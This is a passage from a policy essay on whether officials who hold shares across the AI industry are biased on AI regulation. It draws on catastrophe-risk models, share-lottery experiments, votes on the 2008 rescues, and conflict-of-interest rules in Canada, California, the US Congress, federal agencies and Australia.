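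Each percentage point of catastrophe risk costs B $3,000 in holdings and, if the catastrophe would be fatal, another $100,000 in personal risk. Counting both, B should accept the $30,000 loss if the slowdown lowers the danger by just 0.3 points, instead of the ten needed when only holdings count. For an official with ordinary savings, a sector-wide stake matters much less than staying alive. The stake could still decide the official's choice if the official thought the risk was tiny, or expected a disaster that would ruin companies without killing many people.

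An official with $100 million in AI shares would lose $10 million from the same 10% fall, which is 100 times what people would typically pay to avoid a one-percentage-point risk of death. But rich people will also pay more to avoid that risk, and how much more depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them as their wealth grows.

Charles Jones examined this in an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which asks how long a society should keep using a technology that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. The best time to stop is when a year of life has become worth as much as

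growth rate / yearly risk = 10% / 1% = 10 years of consumption.

Americans now value a year of life at roughly six years of consumption. That figure rises as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while extra life still matters. If it rises slowly (the log utility case), people should run AI for 40 years, consume about 55 times as much and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, they should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a risk of about 4%.

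In this model, a sector-wide stake can mean that the official's own consumption grows faster, for example by 20% a year instead of 10%.

| | Consumption grows 10% a year | Consumption grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Extra money loses value slowly | Stop after 40 years, 33% risk | Stop after 70 years, 50% risk |
| Extra money loses value quickly | Stop after 4.5 years, 4% risk | Stop after 5.5 years, 5% risk |

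A stake in the sector matters a lot to an official who always wants more money and very little to one who already has enough. Nobody can tell from a disclosure form which kind an official is. Very rich officials may be more cautious than their holdings suggest, or they may have become rich because they always want more money.

Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI would extend their lives, because longer life doesn't lose its value the way extra consumption does. An older official might therefore want AI developed quickly even if they owned no shares.

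### The dispute over pacing

In July 2026 AI company employees asked the US government to help develop ways to slow progress at the frontier of AI. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a plan for slowing progress.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access whatever other labs did. He asked for limits on the rate of progress only as part of an agreement, first among companies in democratic countries and later with other governments. He wrote that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Altman of OpenAI and Musk of xAI backed him (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to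 Slow AI Development*), as did Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's technology council, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks said the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to an approval process that would replace product liability. He also questioned the independence of METR, an evaluator that Amodei had named as an example.

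Gan's model gives reasons to doubt that the labs could slow down on their own. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A voluntary agreement among all three would not hold either, because each could gain by secretly speeding up. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29. The accord commits them to safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

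Fudenberg and Koh's model is more favorable to Sacks, because it shows that labs can hold each other back without a government if the danger is high enough and neither can hide its progress for long. But if the labs put such a deal in writing, it could break antitrust law, and Amodei says that some useful coordination would need government support. Sacks's objection to an antitrust waiver therefore makes his own suggestion harder to carry out. As a possible middle course, Gan thinks the government could treat standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, though the model doesn't prove that such an exemption would be harmless.

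In October Sacks commented on a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that its threshold, based on the computing power used to train a model, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In November Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies use regulation to serve themselves.

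### Which positions the models predict

The lab heads asked for a rule that binds everyone and did not promise to slow down alone, as the race models predict of people whose wealth or position depends on one lab. Even Amodei's one-sided promise to let evaluators in fits this prediction, because doing so slows Anthropic only a little and, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, makes it easier for rivals to trust one another.

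Sacks's position does not fit the model of Official B, an investor who owns every lab and would support a binding common rule. But Sacks and his firm kept mostly startups, not the leading labs. Many startups buy their AI from the labs, so they gain when models improve quickly and labs compete on price. A pact among the labs could raise the startups' costs, and a broad safety law could apply to them directly. Venture pay and short fund lives create similar incentives. Someone with his financial interests would plausibly want the labs to keep competing and the startups to stay unregulated, and Sacks has argued for positions close to both.

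However, it took a different model to explain each side. The contest model explains why labs race, joint ownership would explain a call for restraint, and the way venture investors are paid explains a taste for risk. With so many models, one can find a financial motive for almost any opinion about AI, so finding one proves little.

Beliefs about risk explain the same positions just as well. Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely will see a common slowdown as a cartel that makes customers wait and pay more, whether or not they own shares in startups. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years will want a slowdown even if it costs them money. Fudenberg and Koh cite both Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist with stakes across the industry, and Cory Doctorow, a writer and longtime critic of technology companies, for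 the charge that regulation would protect established firms.

The same caution applies to the lab heads. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may have motives other than "public-minded restraint" when they ask for regulation, because common rules relieve each firm of the pressure to cut corners. That is fair, but a rule that serves the labs can also serve the public. In Gan's model, the common rule raises the labs' expected profits mainly by protecting the industry, and presumably everyone else, from disaster. Sacks's charge would be stronger if he could show that the plan shuts out competitors without making anyone safer.

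Holdings could also influence beliefs. An official who would lose money from a slowdown may be quicker to sincerely accept an argument that the danger is small. The dispute can't show whether this happened to anyone, because the people in it chose their own investments. Someone who has always been optimistic about AI will tend to buy AI shares and oppose limits on AI, even if the shares have no effect on their views. Better evidence would come from people who acquired shares by chance.

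## Evidence that holdings change votes and attitudes

When officials choose their own investments, a link between their holdings and their views may exist only because they invested in what they already believed in (the selection problem). *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila, 2013) cites earlier studies in which people's politics strongly predicted whether they owned stocks and which industries they preferred.

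When a lottery decides who receives shares, owners and non-owners start with the same opinions on average, so a large enough difference between them later probably comes from the shares.

### Shares handed out at random

Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, ran such a lottery among 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters before the election of March 2015. They offered 1,036 voters financial assets worth $50 or $100 and gave the other 309 nothing. Most of the assets tracked the real price of an Israeli or Palestinian stock index, or of shares in an Israeli or Palestinian bank or telecom company. For four to seven weeks, participants could trade up to 10% of their holdings each week, and they lost that 10% if they didn't enter a decision.

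Participants answered questions about politics in separate surveys that seemed unrelated to the investments, which reduces the risk that they gave answers they thought the researchers wanted. When Jha and Shayo asked participants at the end what the study could teach, only one mentioned the election.

Left and right in Israel divide mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians, and the left is more willing to negotiate. Left-wing parties won 30.9% of the votes among people offered assets and 24.8% in the control group, while right-wing parties won 31.2% and 35.8%. The two groups had voted almost identically in 2013. The sample included extra swing voters, who change their minds more easily, but after reweighting to match the electorate, the offer of assets still raised the left's vote share by 4.3 percentage points and lowered the right's by 5.1 points.

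The change also lasted. A year later, among the 943 participants who said how they would vote if there were an election that day, those who had been offered assets were 4.9 percentage points more likely to choose the left.

Peace overtures tend to raise Israeli and Palestinian share prices, so the new shareholders had a financial reason to vote for the left. To test whether this mattered, Jha and Shayo cashed out a third of the treatment group the weekend before the election. These people could no longer gain from the result, at least through the experiment, but they moved at least as far to the left as the others. On a scale from 0 for a right-wing vote to 1 for a left-wing vote, people who still held assets moved 0.038 to the left, and those who had been cashed out moved 0.077. Offering $100 had little more effect than offering $50.

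Participants in Jha and Shayo's study seem to have changed their minds about what was good for Israel. They became more likely to think that a peace agreement would help the country's economy, but no more likely to think that it would help their own finances. They also followed the financial press more. Jha and Shayo call this part of their analysis exploratory. The two attitudes they consider most important, the weight people gave to economic issues and the expected benefit of peace to the economy, explain only about 30% of the increase in support for peace initiatives.

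*Financial market exposure increases generalized trust* (Jha, Shayo and Weiss, 2025) reports that people offered assets in the same experiment were also about 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to say that most people can be trusted. In the control group, 23.8% said so. The researchers had expected trust to rise only if the assets gained value, but it also rose among people whose assigned stock fell.

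A second experiment, published in 2021, took place in England. Margalit and Shayo, in *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, gave people money to invest over six weeks. An early draft, *How do Markets Shape Preferences?* (Margalit and Shayo, 2017), describes the groups in detail:

| Group | People | What they invested in |
|---|---|---|
| Real stocks | 1,560 | £50 in three companies, one each from technology, cars, and wine and spirits |
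| Fantasy money | 311 | The same companies, with no real money |
| Sports | 312 | £50 in assets that tracked the ratings of US baseball teams |
| Control | 520 | Nothing |

The draft measures values with questions about inequality, redistribution, fairness and the role of luck in success. The real-stock group moved right by 11% to 14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the shift across all the investing groups largely persisted a year later. The real-stock group was also about 7.5 percentage points more likely to support letting citizens invest their national insurance savings in the stock market, an increase of nearly a third. It moved right on market regulation and taxation, but not on spending for the unemployed.

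The fantasy and sports groups moved less, and their changes were not statistically significant. This suggests that both real money and real companies matter, but the two groups were small. On the draft's index, the estimated shift is 0.12 for real stocks and 0.05 for fantasy money, and the fantasy estimate has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.075. Fantasy money could therefore have had as large an effect as real stocks. If so, the English result would be closer to the Israeli one, where having money at stake on election day made no difference.

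In both countries, people who owned assets moved toward policies that investors generally welcome. This did not always mean moving right, since in Israel they moved left on peace and hardly moved on economic policy.

### Shares that came with a telephone line

Until the 1990s, Finns who wanted a landline usually had to buy a certificate of membership in their local telephone company, which its customers owned. Late in the decade, three of these 17 companies became listed corporations and turned the certificates into shares. About 120,000 people who had never owned listed stock became shareholders because of where they had a telephone.

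Kaustia and colleagues compared results from the 1995 and 2003 parliamentary elections in these areas with results elsewhere, using data from about 2,300 postal areas. In the published version of *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior*, the vote share of right-of-center parties rose by 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points in the affected areas.

The three companies chose to convert, perhaps partly because their customers already liked markets. Kaustia and colleagues therefore matched each converting area with others that had similar incomes, education, past right-of-center support and trends in that support. This removes much of the concern, but an area's politics could still have started to change for some other reason just when its telephone company converted. The data also describe areas rather than people, so they don't show whether the new shareholders themselves changed their votes.

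Money is again a poor explanation, because the customers already owned the telephone company and the conversion only changed the form of their ownership. After the conversion, a cut of one percentage point in the tax rate would have been worth about 60 cents a year more to them than before. Kaustia and colleagues think it more likely that becoming shareholders drew people's attention to investors' concerns.

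### Members of Congress and the 2008 rescues

Researchers can't assign shares to legislators at random, but they can compare legislators' holdings with their votes because the US Congress publishes both. In 2008 the House of Representatives voted twice on a plan to spend $700 billion supporting banks and other financial firms, rejecting the first version on September 29 and passing the second on October 3.

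About 30% of House members owned shares in financial institutions, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Many politicians voting for the TARP bailout protected their own wealth*. Members' investments in the sector totaled between $23.3 million and $74.5 million. If these shareholders held all of it, they averaged roughly $180,000 to $570,000 each, a range that includes Official B's $300,000 stake in AI. A rescue that saved a tenth of that value would have been worth $18,000 to $57,000 to the average shareholder.

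Tahoun and van Lent (2019), in *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy*, estimate that representatives were almost 60% more likely to support the rescue if the crisis affected their personal wealth. They consider three explanations. Representatives may have voted to protect their money, understood the crisis better because they were watching their own shares fall, or bought the shares because they already thought banks were vital to the economy.

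Several of their tests address the last possibility. Members who had owned financial shares before the crisis but no longer did were not especially likely to support the rescue, although they had presumably once had the same faith in banks. This test is useful but not decisive, because some of them may have sold after losing that faith. Financial holdings also didn't predict votes on unrelated bills, which they might have done if a certain kind of politician simply tended to own financial shares.

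Tahoun and van Lent also looked at the pension plans of members' spouses. The returns on these plans in 2008 were strongly associated with the vote. A member's opinion of banks can't have caused the returns, but it could have influenced how much of the plan was in stocks, if couples invest alike. Pension plans are usually spread over the whole market, so this test may be better evidence about whole-market stakes than about sector-wide ones.

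To account for party and constituency, Tahoun and van Lent compared investors with non-investors from the same party who had similar ideologies, campaign donations and levels of voter opposition to the rescue. The investors were still more likely to vote yes. But they concede that they can't fully separate self-interest from information or belief, which would require random assignment. Their early draft, *Personal wealth interests of politicians and government intervention in the economy*, found the association in the House but not in the Senate, where there are far fewer votes to compare.

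*The Private Interests of Public Officials* (Peterson and Grose, 2020) studied five House votes using more than 100,000 assets coded from members' disclosure forms. The analysis controlled for party, ideology, total wealth, campaign contributions from the industry, and the income, unemployment, voting record and industry employment of each member's district. The table shows how much more likely members were to vote yes if affected shares made up an unusually large part of their stocks (one standard deviation above average) than if they owned none. The last column divides each estimate by its standard error.

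| House vote | Affected shares | Change in chance of a yes vote | Estimate ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting banks and insurers merge, 1999 | Citicorp, Travelers | +1.1 points | 1.4 |
| Loosening rules on derivatives, 2000 | Five large banks | No clear change | 1.2 |
| Financial rescue, first vote, 2008 | Failed or restructured financial firms | +5 points | 1.7 |
| Financial rescue, second vote, 2008 | Failed or restructured financial firms | +5 points | 1.4 |
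| Car industry rescue, 2008 | General Motors, Ford | +8 points | 3.2 |

Researchers usually want the last figure to be about 2 or more before they rule out chance, and only the car vote meets that standard. Peterson and Grose use a looser standard, so they count three of the others as significant. All five estimates are in the expected direction, which gives some support for an effect, but the study's evidence is weaker than its summary suggests.

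The two studies' estimates also differ widely. If "almost 60% more likely" means a proportional increase, it would raise a member's chance of voting yes from 40% to almost 64%, far more than five points. The studies measure holdings differently. Peterson and Grose use the affected shares as a proportion of a member's stocks rather than their dollar value. By their measure, a member whose only stock is $2,000 of Ford has a larger stake than one with $50,000 of Ford in a $1 million stock portfolio, though the second has 25 times as much to gain.

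Even if the effect is real, it may not have changed the outcome. If all 130 or so House members with shares in financial firms were five percentage points more likely to vote yes, their holdings would have added six or seven votes. The first version of the rescue failed by 23 votes and the second passed by 92.

Peterson and Grose also tested general exposure to the stock market. Among members with the same total wealth, each extra $100,000 in equities was associated with about 7% higher odds of voting for the car rescue. The links with the other votes were weaker, and general exposure predicted votes less consistently than shares in the affected companies did. This fits the difference between Official B and Official C. But Peterson and Grose count stocks, mutual funds and retirement accounts together as equities, so their results can't show whether $100,000 in a fund has the same influence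 as $100,000 in shares the member picked.

Peterson nevertheless said in NC State's *Study Suggests Financial Holdings Influenced Key Votes For House Lawmakers* that "an easy fix" would be for members to move their investments into mutual funds or a blind trust. But a fund of bank shares would leave a member with the same reason to vote for a bank rescue.

### Sector-wide stakes

Neither lottery gave anyone a sector-wide stake. English participants owned shares in companies from three industries. Some Israelis received a stake in a stock index and others shares in a single company, but Jha and Shayo's article compares Israeli assets with Palestinian ones, not indexes with companies. The Finns each owned shares in one telephone company, but Kaustia and colleagues measured support for parties, not opinions on telecom policy.

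Jha and Shayo left companies with obvious ties to national defense out of their portfolios, and they think that large stakes in firms that profit from conflict would have weakened the effect on support for peace. Someone who owns a broad index may come to see war as bad for the economy, while someone who owns only arms makers may see it as a source of orders. By the same reasoning, Official B would pay attention to what helps AI companies and Official C to what helps the whole economy. This is plausible, but neither lottery experiment tested it.

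The rescue votes can't test it either. The financial crisis lowered the value of non-financial shares, bonds and real estate as well as bank shares, so an investor in the whole market also had good reason to want the banks saved. Official B and Official C would both have gained from a rescue. A better test would use votes in which one industry gains at the expense of others, as in the earlier example of cheap electricity for AI companies.

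Farm policy can set a sector's interests against the public's, because support for farmers often costs taxpayers or shoppers money. Peterson and Grose describe a 1983 study by Welch and Peters that found no direct effect of legislators' agricultural holdings on their farm votes. One old study doesn't settle much, but it is a reason not to assume that every sector-wide stake influences votes.

Total wealth can also make it hard to isolate the effect of particular holdings. In *Democratization, Personal Wealth of Politicians and Voting Behavior*, Machielsen (2026) found that richer Dutch legislators between about 1850 and 1920 were more likely to vote against fiscal legislation. An official with $50 million in AI shares might oppose taxes or regulation simply because they are rich, whatever they had invested in.

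There is direct evidence that owning assets can change people's political opinions, even when they have almost nothing to gain. There is also direct evidence that members of Congress with money in an industry were more likely to vote to rescue it, though the evidence that the money caused the votes is incomplete. The claim that a sector-wide stake leads an official to favor the sector at everyone else's expense is an inference from these findings and from calculations of who gains.

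### From voters and legislators to regulators

The lottery stakes were tiny. The smaller one was worth less than an average day's pay in Israel, while Official B would gain $30,000 from the electricity policy. Jha and Shayo note that larger stakes could create a direct financial motive, which theirs did not. The experiments therefore can't rule out that officials vote or make rules for money, and the only evidence in this section on large stakes comes from legislators who chose their own holdings.

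Experience with investing also affects how much holdings change attitudes. About 60% of the English participants had never invested in the stock market. In Israel, the shift in attitudes toward peace was about 40% larger among people who hadn't recently traded shares than in the whole sample. A venture capitalist such as David Sacks has followed markets for decades. He would probably learn little from one more technology holding, and if investing shaped his views, it did so long before he entered government.

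In their experiment, Jha and Shayo cashed out some Israelis' assets before the election. These people changed their votes at least as much as those who still held their assets. An official who sells AI shares on taking office loses the financial motive but may keep opinions that came from owning them.

Holdings could influence regulators more or less than they influence legislators. Peterson and Grose expect personal holdings to matter most on complicated questions that voters don't follow, and most of a regulator's work involves such questions. But Section 208 requires executive-branch regulators with large holdings to stay out of many decisions, while members of Congress can vote on almost anything, so the regulators who remain should have less at stake. Peterson and Grose cite one earlier study, by Peterson, in which officials at an administrative agency made decisions that served their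 own financial interests. That study is closer to the case of an AI regulator than studies of House votes are, but it covers only one agency.

Researchers could fairly cheaply run the missing experiment on whether sector-wide owners come to think differently from whole-market owners. They could randomly give people the same sum in one AI company, an AI fund or a whole-market fund, and then ask them about policies that help the AI industry at other industries' expense. The £50 stakes of the 1,560 people in the English real-stock group came to £78,000. However, the participants would be ordinary savers with small sums, not officials writing the rules.

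## Rules that excuse or forbid sector-wide stakes

Legislatures and agencies have had to write conflict rules without knowing how much a sector-wide stake changes an official's decisions. Some rules excuse any interest that the official shares with a large enough class of people. Others forbid officials to own anything in the industry they oversee, so that nobody has to judge each decision separately. Official B, who has $300,000 invested equally in three AI firms, is a good test case for both kinds of rule.

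### Canada and decisions "of general application"

Canada's *Conflict of Interest Act* (2006) bars ministers and other senior appointees from using their powers in ways that could further their private interests. But under the Act, a private interest does not include an interest in a matter that is "of general application" or that affects the official as part of a broad class.

The leading case concerns Bill Morneau, who as finance minister introduced a pension bill in October 2016. He still indirectly held just over a million shares in Morneau Shepell, the largest administrator of retirement and benefits plans in Canada. The bill would have created a new type of pension plan that needed valuing every year instead of every three, creating new billable work for administrators. Mario Dion, then the ethics commissioner, cleared him in *Morneau Report* (2018) because the law being amended covered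 about 18,000 employers and 853,000 employees, and the bill did not single out any group among them. Dion relied on a 2011 ruling that members of Parliament who farmed grain could vote on reorganizing the Canadian Wheat Board because about 70,000 farmers shared their interest.

The two cases are less alike than Dion's reasoning suggests. The 70,000 farmers all stood to gain or lose in the same way as the members of Parliament, but most of the 18,000 employers would have been buying the services that Morneau's company sold. Morneau could argue more convincingly that the bill's effect on his company would be small, because only 7% of Canadian pension plans came under the federal law and the company expected no material effect. But Dion's conclusion did not depend on the size of the effect.

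Dion's test is whether a decision applies to everyone regulated "within an area of activity". A safety-testing rule for all AI developers would seem to meet it, even if there were only three developers. Official B could then help write the rule in Canada, but in the United States the rule would probably be a particular matter, so Section 208 would disqualify B.

Canada makes up for some of this by restricting what officials own. Senior officials must sell publicly traded shares or put them in a blind trust within 120 days of appointment. Those who are not ministers or parliamentary secretaries may be allowed to keep up to $60,000 of such assets, according to the ethics commissioner's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (von Finckenstein, 2026). An official can give the trustee general instructions about risk but can't name an industry, so B couldn't ask for more AI shares. However, the trustee can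 keep the ones B already had.

The law also exempts open-ended mutual funds, whatever they invest in. A minister could therefore own a mutual fund full of AI companies and take part in making a rule for the whole industry. The commissioner wants the government to be able to exempt other low-risk assets, such as exchange-traded funds. Such an exemption is reasonable for a fund that tracks a broad index but much less so for one that holds only chipmakers.

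### Mark Carney and Brookfield

Prime Minister Mark Carney used to chair the board of Brookfield Asset Management, which invests in property, infrastructure and energy. When he took office he put his assets, including interests related to Brookfield, in a blind trust. A Brookfield executive told Parliament that the company's stock options and deferred share units, including those held by former staff, rise in value with its share price.

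Carney knows what he put in the trust, so in July 2025 he and the commissioner agreed on a conflict-of-interest screen. Under the screen, officials keep certain files away from him and another minister decides them. The screen lists 103 companies. Brookfield owns about 2,000, but the commissioner accepted that Carney's interest in the others was minimal.

The screen lets Carney deal with matters of general application unless the listed companies have a disproportionate interest in them. The Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister, said in the Government of Canada's *Review of the Conflict of Interest Act* (2025) that the screen may still cover matters affecting whole sectors, such as nuclear power, renewable energy, airlines and credit cards. By November 2025 officials had decided 13 cases. They applied the screen in six but not in the other seven, which included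 two tax measures they considered to be of general application. Two of the six screened cases also involved changes to the tax system.

By June 2026 the screen had kept Carney out of at least 17 deliberations, including those on the national nuclear energy strategy and a $3.1 billion injection into the federal housing agency (Osman 2026, *Carney abstained from at least 17 government deliberations over potential conflicts*). A strategy for a whole industry would probably have counted as general application under Dion's test, so Carney's screen is stricter than the Morneau ruling, at least for the companies on the list.

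Critics want the law changed. The campaign group Democracy Watch calls the "general application" and "broad class" exclusions the Act's two biggest loopholes. Its co-founder Duff Conacher says that they exempt 99% of decisions, but the Privy Council Office notes that he gave no evidence for the figure. Scott Thurlow, a lawyer, gave the example of a legislator with a $1 billion fund who votes for a capital gains tax cut that applies to everyone. Thurlow accepted that the legislator would gain a lot but defended the exclusion because he doubted that legislators could vote on anything without it.

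In April 2026, the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons recommended narrowing the exclusion for general decisions as it applies to prime ministers, ministers and parliamentary secretaries (*Review of the Conflict of Interest Act*, 2026). A general decision would count as a conflict if their finances were so extensive that they could foreseeably gain a material benefit, "even if it is economy-wide", with exceptions for matters such as routine taxation. The committee also recommended requiring prime ministers to sell all their controlled assets within 60 days. Its Liberal members dissented, calling the narrower exclusion "an invitation to paralysis" and saying that several recommendations targeted Prime Minister Mark Carney personally.

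The committee's proposal improves on the Morneau test by considering how much the official gains. But it would also cover a prime minister with $50 million in an index fund, who would make $500,000 from a budget that raised the whole market by 1%. That prime minister's interests are much closer to the country's than Official B's are. The word "disproportionate" in Carney's screen separates the two cases better, because Official B gains from favoring one industry, while an index investor mostly gains when the whole economy does.

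The dispute was still going on in late November 2026. In *Q&A*, Legree (2026) interviewed the committee's Conservative chair, John Brassard, who wanted Carney to divest fully before awarding further contracts. As of January 2026, Parliament had last amended the Act in August 2024, according to the Government of Canada's consolidated text, *Conflict of Interest*.

Quebec's code has no exclusion for general decisions. The province's ethics commissioner asks whether a private interest could compromise a member's independent judgment. That test suits sector-wide stakes well, but two commissioners could easily apply it differently, and an official can't calculate the result in advance.

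### California's 25% threshold

California's Political Reform Act requires state and local officials to stay out of a decision that would materially affect their finances, unless the effect is indistinguishable from the effect on "the public generally". To qualify for this exception, the official must show the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's ethics regulator, that the decision affects a significant segment of the public and that the effect on the official is not unique. A significant segment usually means at least 25% of the businesses, the real property or the individuals in the official's jurisdiction. The threshold is 15% of residential property if the official's only interest is their own home.

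AI developers make up far less than 25% of the businesses in California, so Official B could not use the exception for a rule about them. A rule for every business that uses AI might pass the 25% test. B could still fail the second test, because the regulation treats an effect as unique if several similar interests add up to a much greater effect than a single interest would have. Of all these rules, this one addresses sector-wide stakes most clearly, because an official with shares in ten affected firms can't claim to be in the same position as someone with shares in one.

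The 25% threshold also has a weakness, because it counts businesses regardless of how much each one gains. A decision could give 25% of businesses a few dollars each and three AI firms a fortune. Whether the official is excused would then depend entirely on the uniqueness test.

California also leaves diversified mutual funds out of its definition of an investment, if they are registered under the Investment Company Act of 1940. The US Office of Government Ethics considered a test based on that law in 1995 but dropped it. If California reads "diversified" as the 1940 law does, an S&P 500 fund could lose the exemption if a few technology companies grew too large. That would give officials a warning that the federal rules don't, but it would also force many of them to reconsider ordinary retirement savings.

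### Members of Congress and judges

Andrew Stark, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, told the Canadian committee that the exclusion for general decisions began in the United States to let lawmakers vote when their own interests were not disproportionate. He questioned whether it should extend to cabinet ministers, who have far more control over a decision than one legislator among hundreds.

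House Rule III requires members to vote unless they have a "direct personal or pecuniary interest" in the question. Under long-standing precedents, members can vote when their interest is shared by a whole class of people, and they decide for themselves whether to abstain. The House Ethics Committee urges more caution when members go beyond voting, such as by sponsoring a bill or contacting an agency. As a House member, Official B could vote on any AI law.

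Senate Rule XXXVII is stricter on paper. Senators may not knowingly use their position to advance legislation if a principal purpose is to further only their own finances or those of "a limited class of persons or enterprises" to which they, their family or businesses they control belong. Three AI firms would surely be a limited class. But a senator with $100,000 of shares in each firm doesn't control any of them, so the senator probably doesn't belong to the class. A bill's sponsor can also nearly always point to some public purpose.

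The same rule is stricter for Senate staff. Committee employees above a low pay threshold must sell substantial holdings that the committee's work may directly affect, unless the Ethics Committee lets them keep the holdings or they arrange to stay out of the matter. A staff member who drafts an AI bill might have to sell shares that a senator voting on it can keep.

Federal judges have the strictest rule for shares and one of the loosest for funds. Under 28 U.S.C. § 455, a judge who knowingly owns even one share in a party must withdraw. But a stake in a mutual fund doesn't count as a financial interest in the companies the fund owns, unless the judge helps manage the fund. This exception has no dollar limit, and the law has no separate category for sector funds.

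Suppose a publisher sues a fourth AI firm, W, for training its models on copyrighted books. Official B, now a judge, owns shares in X, Y and Z, which are not parties to the case, but a ruling for W could raise the value of all three. Under a broader clause covering other interests, B has to withdraw only if the outcome could "substantially" affect those shares. In 1986 a federal appeals court refused, in *In re Placid Oil*, to make judges withdraw from every case that involves an industry in which they own shares, especially one as large as banking. AI developers are a much smaller group than banks, so a court could reasonably decide differently for B, but the ruling shows how reluctant courts are to require withdrawal over shares in an industry.

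| Rule | Official B owns shares in three AI firms | Official B owns an AI fund instead |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, minister | Must sell or use a blind trust, then can probably help write an industry-wide rule | Can keep an open-ended fund and probably help write the rule |
| California | Must stay out of a rule aimed at AI developers | Depends on whether the fund counts as diversified |
| US House | Can vote | Can vote |
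| US Senate | Can vote, and can probably sponsor the bill | The same |
| US federal judge | Must stay out of cases in which X, Y or Z is a party | Can usually hear those cases too |

### Agencies that forbid the industry

Several US agencies ban certain holdings as well as requiring recusal. At the Food and Drug Administration, employees who file financial disclosure reports may not own shares in a "significantly regulated organization", generally one that gets at least 10% of its sales from products the agency regulates. The ban also covers their spouses and minor children. It allows funds only if the prospectus doesn't indicate an objective or practice of concentrating on such companies. Lower-ranking employees may own up to about $15,000 in one regulated company if all their regulated holdings make up less than half of the family's investments.

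The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a list of companies whose securities many of its employees may not own. The ban also covers energy and utility funds with more than 25% of their assets in the listed companies. A 1977 law forbids Energy Department supervisors to own shares or bonds of energy companies, though the secretary can waive this for exceptional hardship.

These bans would solve Official B's problem, which recusal can't. B would have to sell the shares in all three firms before regulating them, whether the decision was a license, an industry-wide rule or a broad strategy. Official C could keep the whole-market fund. But the bans cover only the companies an agency regulates, and its decisions affect other companies too. A nuclear regulator can't own stock in Constellation Energy, which is restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, but can own stock in Microsoft, which has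 agreed to buy the power.

### The Federal Reserve and Kevin Warsh

The Federal Reserve has a special difficulty because its most important decision, the level of interest rates, affects nearly every asset. Recusal does not solve this, since a chair who withdrew whenever a decision affected their savings would never set interest rates.

In 2021 the presidents of the Dallas and Boston Reserve Banks, Robert Kaplan and Eric Rosengren, left office after reports that they had traded during 2020, when the Fed was rescuing financial markets. In February 2022 the Fed's policy-setting committee adopted new rules that bar senior officials from buying individual shares or sector funds and from holding individual bonds, cryptocurrencies or commodities. Officials must also give 45 days' notice of a trade, get approval for it and keep what they buy for at least a year.

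Kevin Warsh, President Trump's choice to chair the Fed, signed an ethics agreement in April 2026 that shows how such rules work for someone with a complicated portfolio (Office of Government Ethics, 2026). He agreed to sell his interests in 60 entities linked to the Duquesne Family Office, an investment firm, within 90 days of confirmation, and in three others before starting work. He also agreed to sell three Bessemer venture funds, two startups (including the AI company Hebbia), and a long list of municipal bonds.

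Warsh had to sell many of these funds because confidentiality agreements barred him from disclosing their holdings. Ethics officials can't tell which decisions would affect a fund without knowing what it owns. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, by contrast, kept his stakes in venture funds and promised to stay out of matters affecting them.

Warsh would still keep shares in the delivery company UPS, which is consistent with a rule that stops officials from buying individual stocks but doesn't make them sell all those they already own. His wife would keep her equity in Estée Lauder and the venture firm TAW Ventures. He promised to stay out of particular matters that directly affect those companies unless he gets a waiver. The promise wouldn't cover interest-rate decisions, because they are broad policy.

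The agreement also lets an account manager buy diversified funds for Warsh without his approval. The Fed's ban on sector funds is stricter, but it doesn't cover AI companies held through an S&P 500 fund. If lower interest rates raise the value of AI shares more than that of other shares, investors in an index fund get part of that gain.

### Australia looks at the minister's field

Australia's Code of Conduct for Ministers, which the Albanese government issued in 2022, requires ministers to sell their interests in companies. They may keep a pension fund or a publicly listed managed fund if it is broadly diversified and they have no influence over its investment decisions. The fund must also not invest "to any significant extent" in a business sector that could conflict with the minister's duties.

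This test differs usefully from the American one because it depends on the minister's job and on what a fund invests in, not only on the fund's stated policy. An environment minister could own a technology fund that the minister in charge of AI could not.

The code doesn't define "significant extent". If AI-related companies make up nearly half of an S&P 500 fund, a minister who regulates AI could hardly call the exposure insignificant. Financial firms make up roughly a third of Australia's main share index, so a strict reading of the code would stop the treasurer from owning an ordinary Australian index fund. The prime minister decides how to apply the code and can avoid such results, but can also excuse an ally.

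### The bills on congressional trading

Members of the US Congress must disclose their trades but may own any shares they like. The main proposals to change this differ in how they would treat existing holdings.

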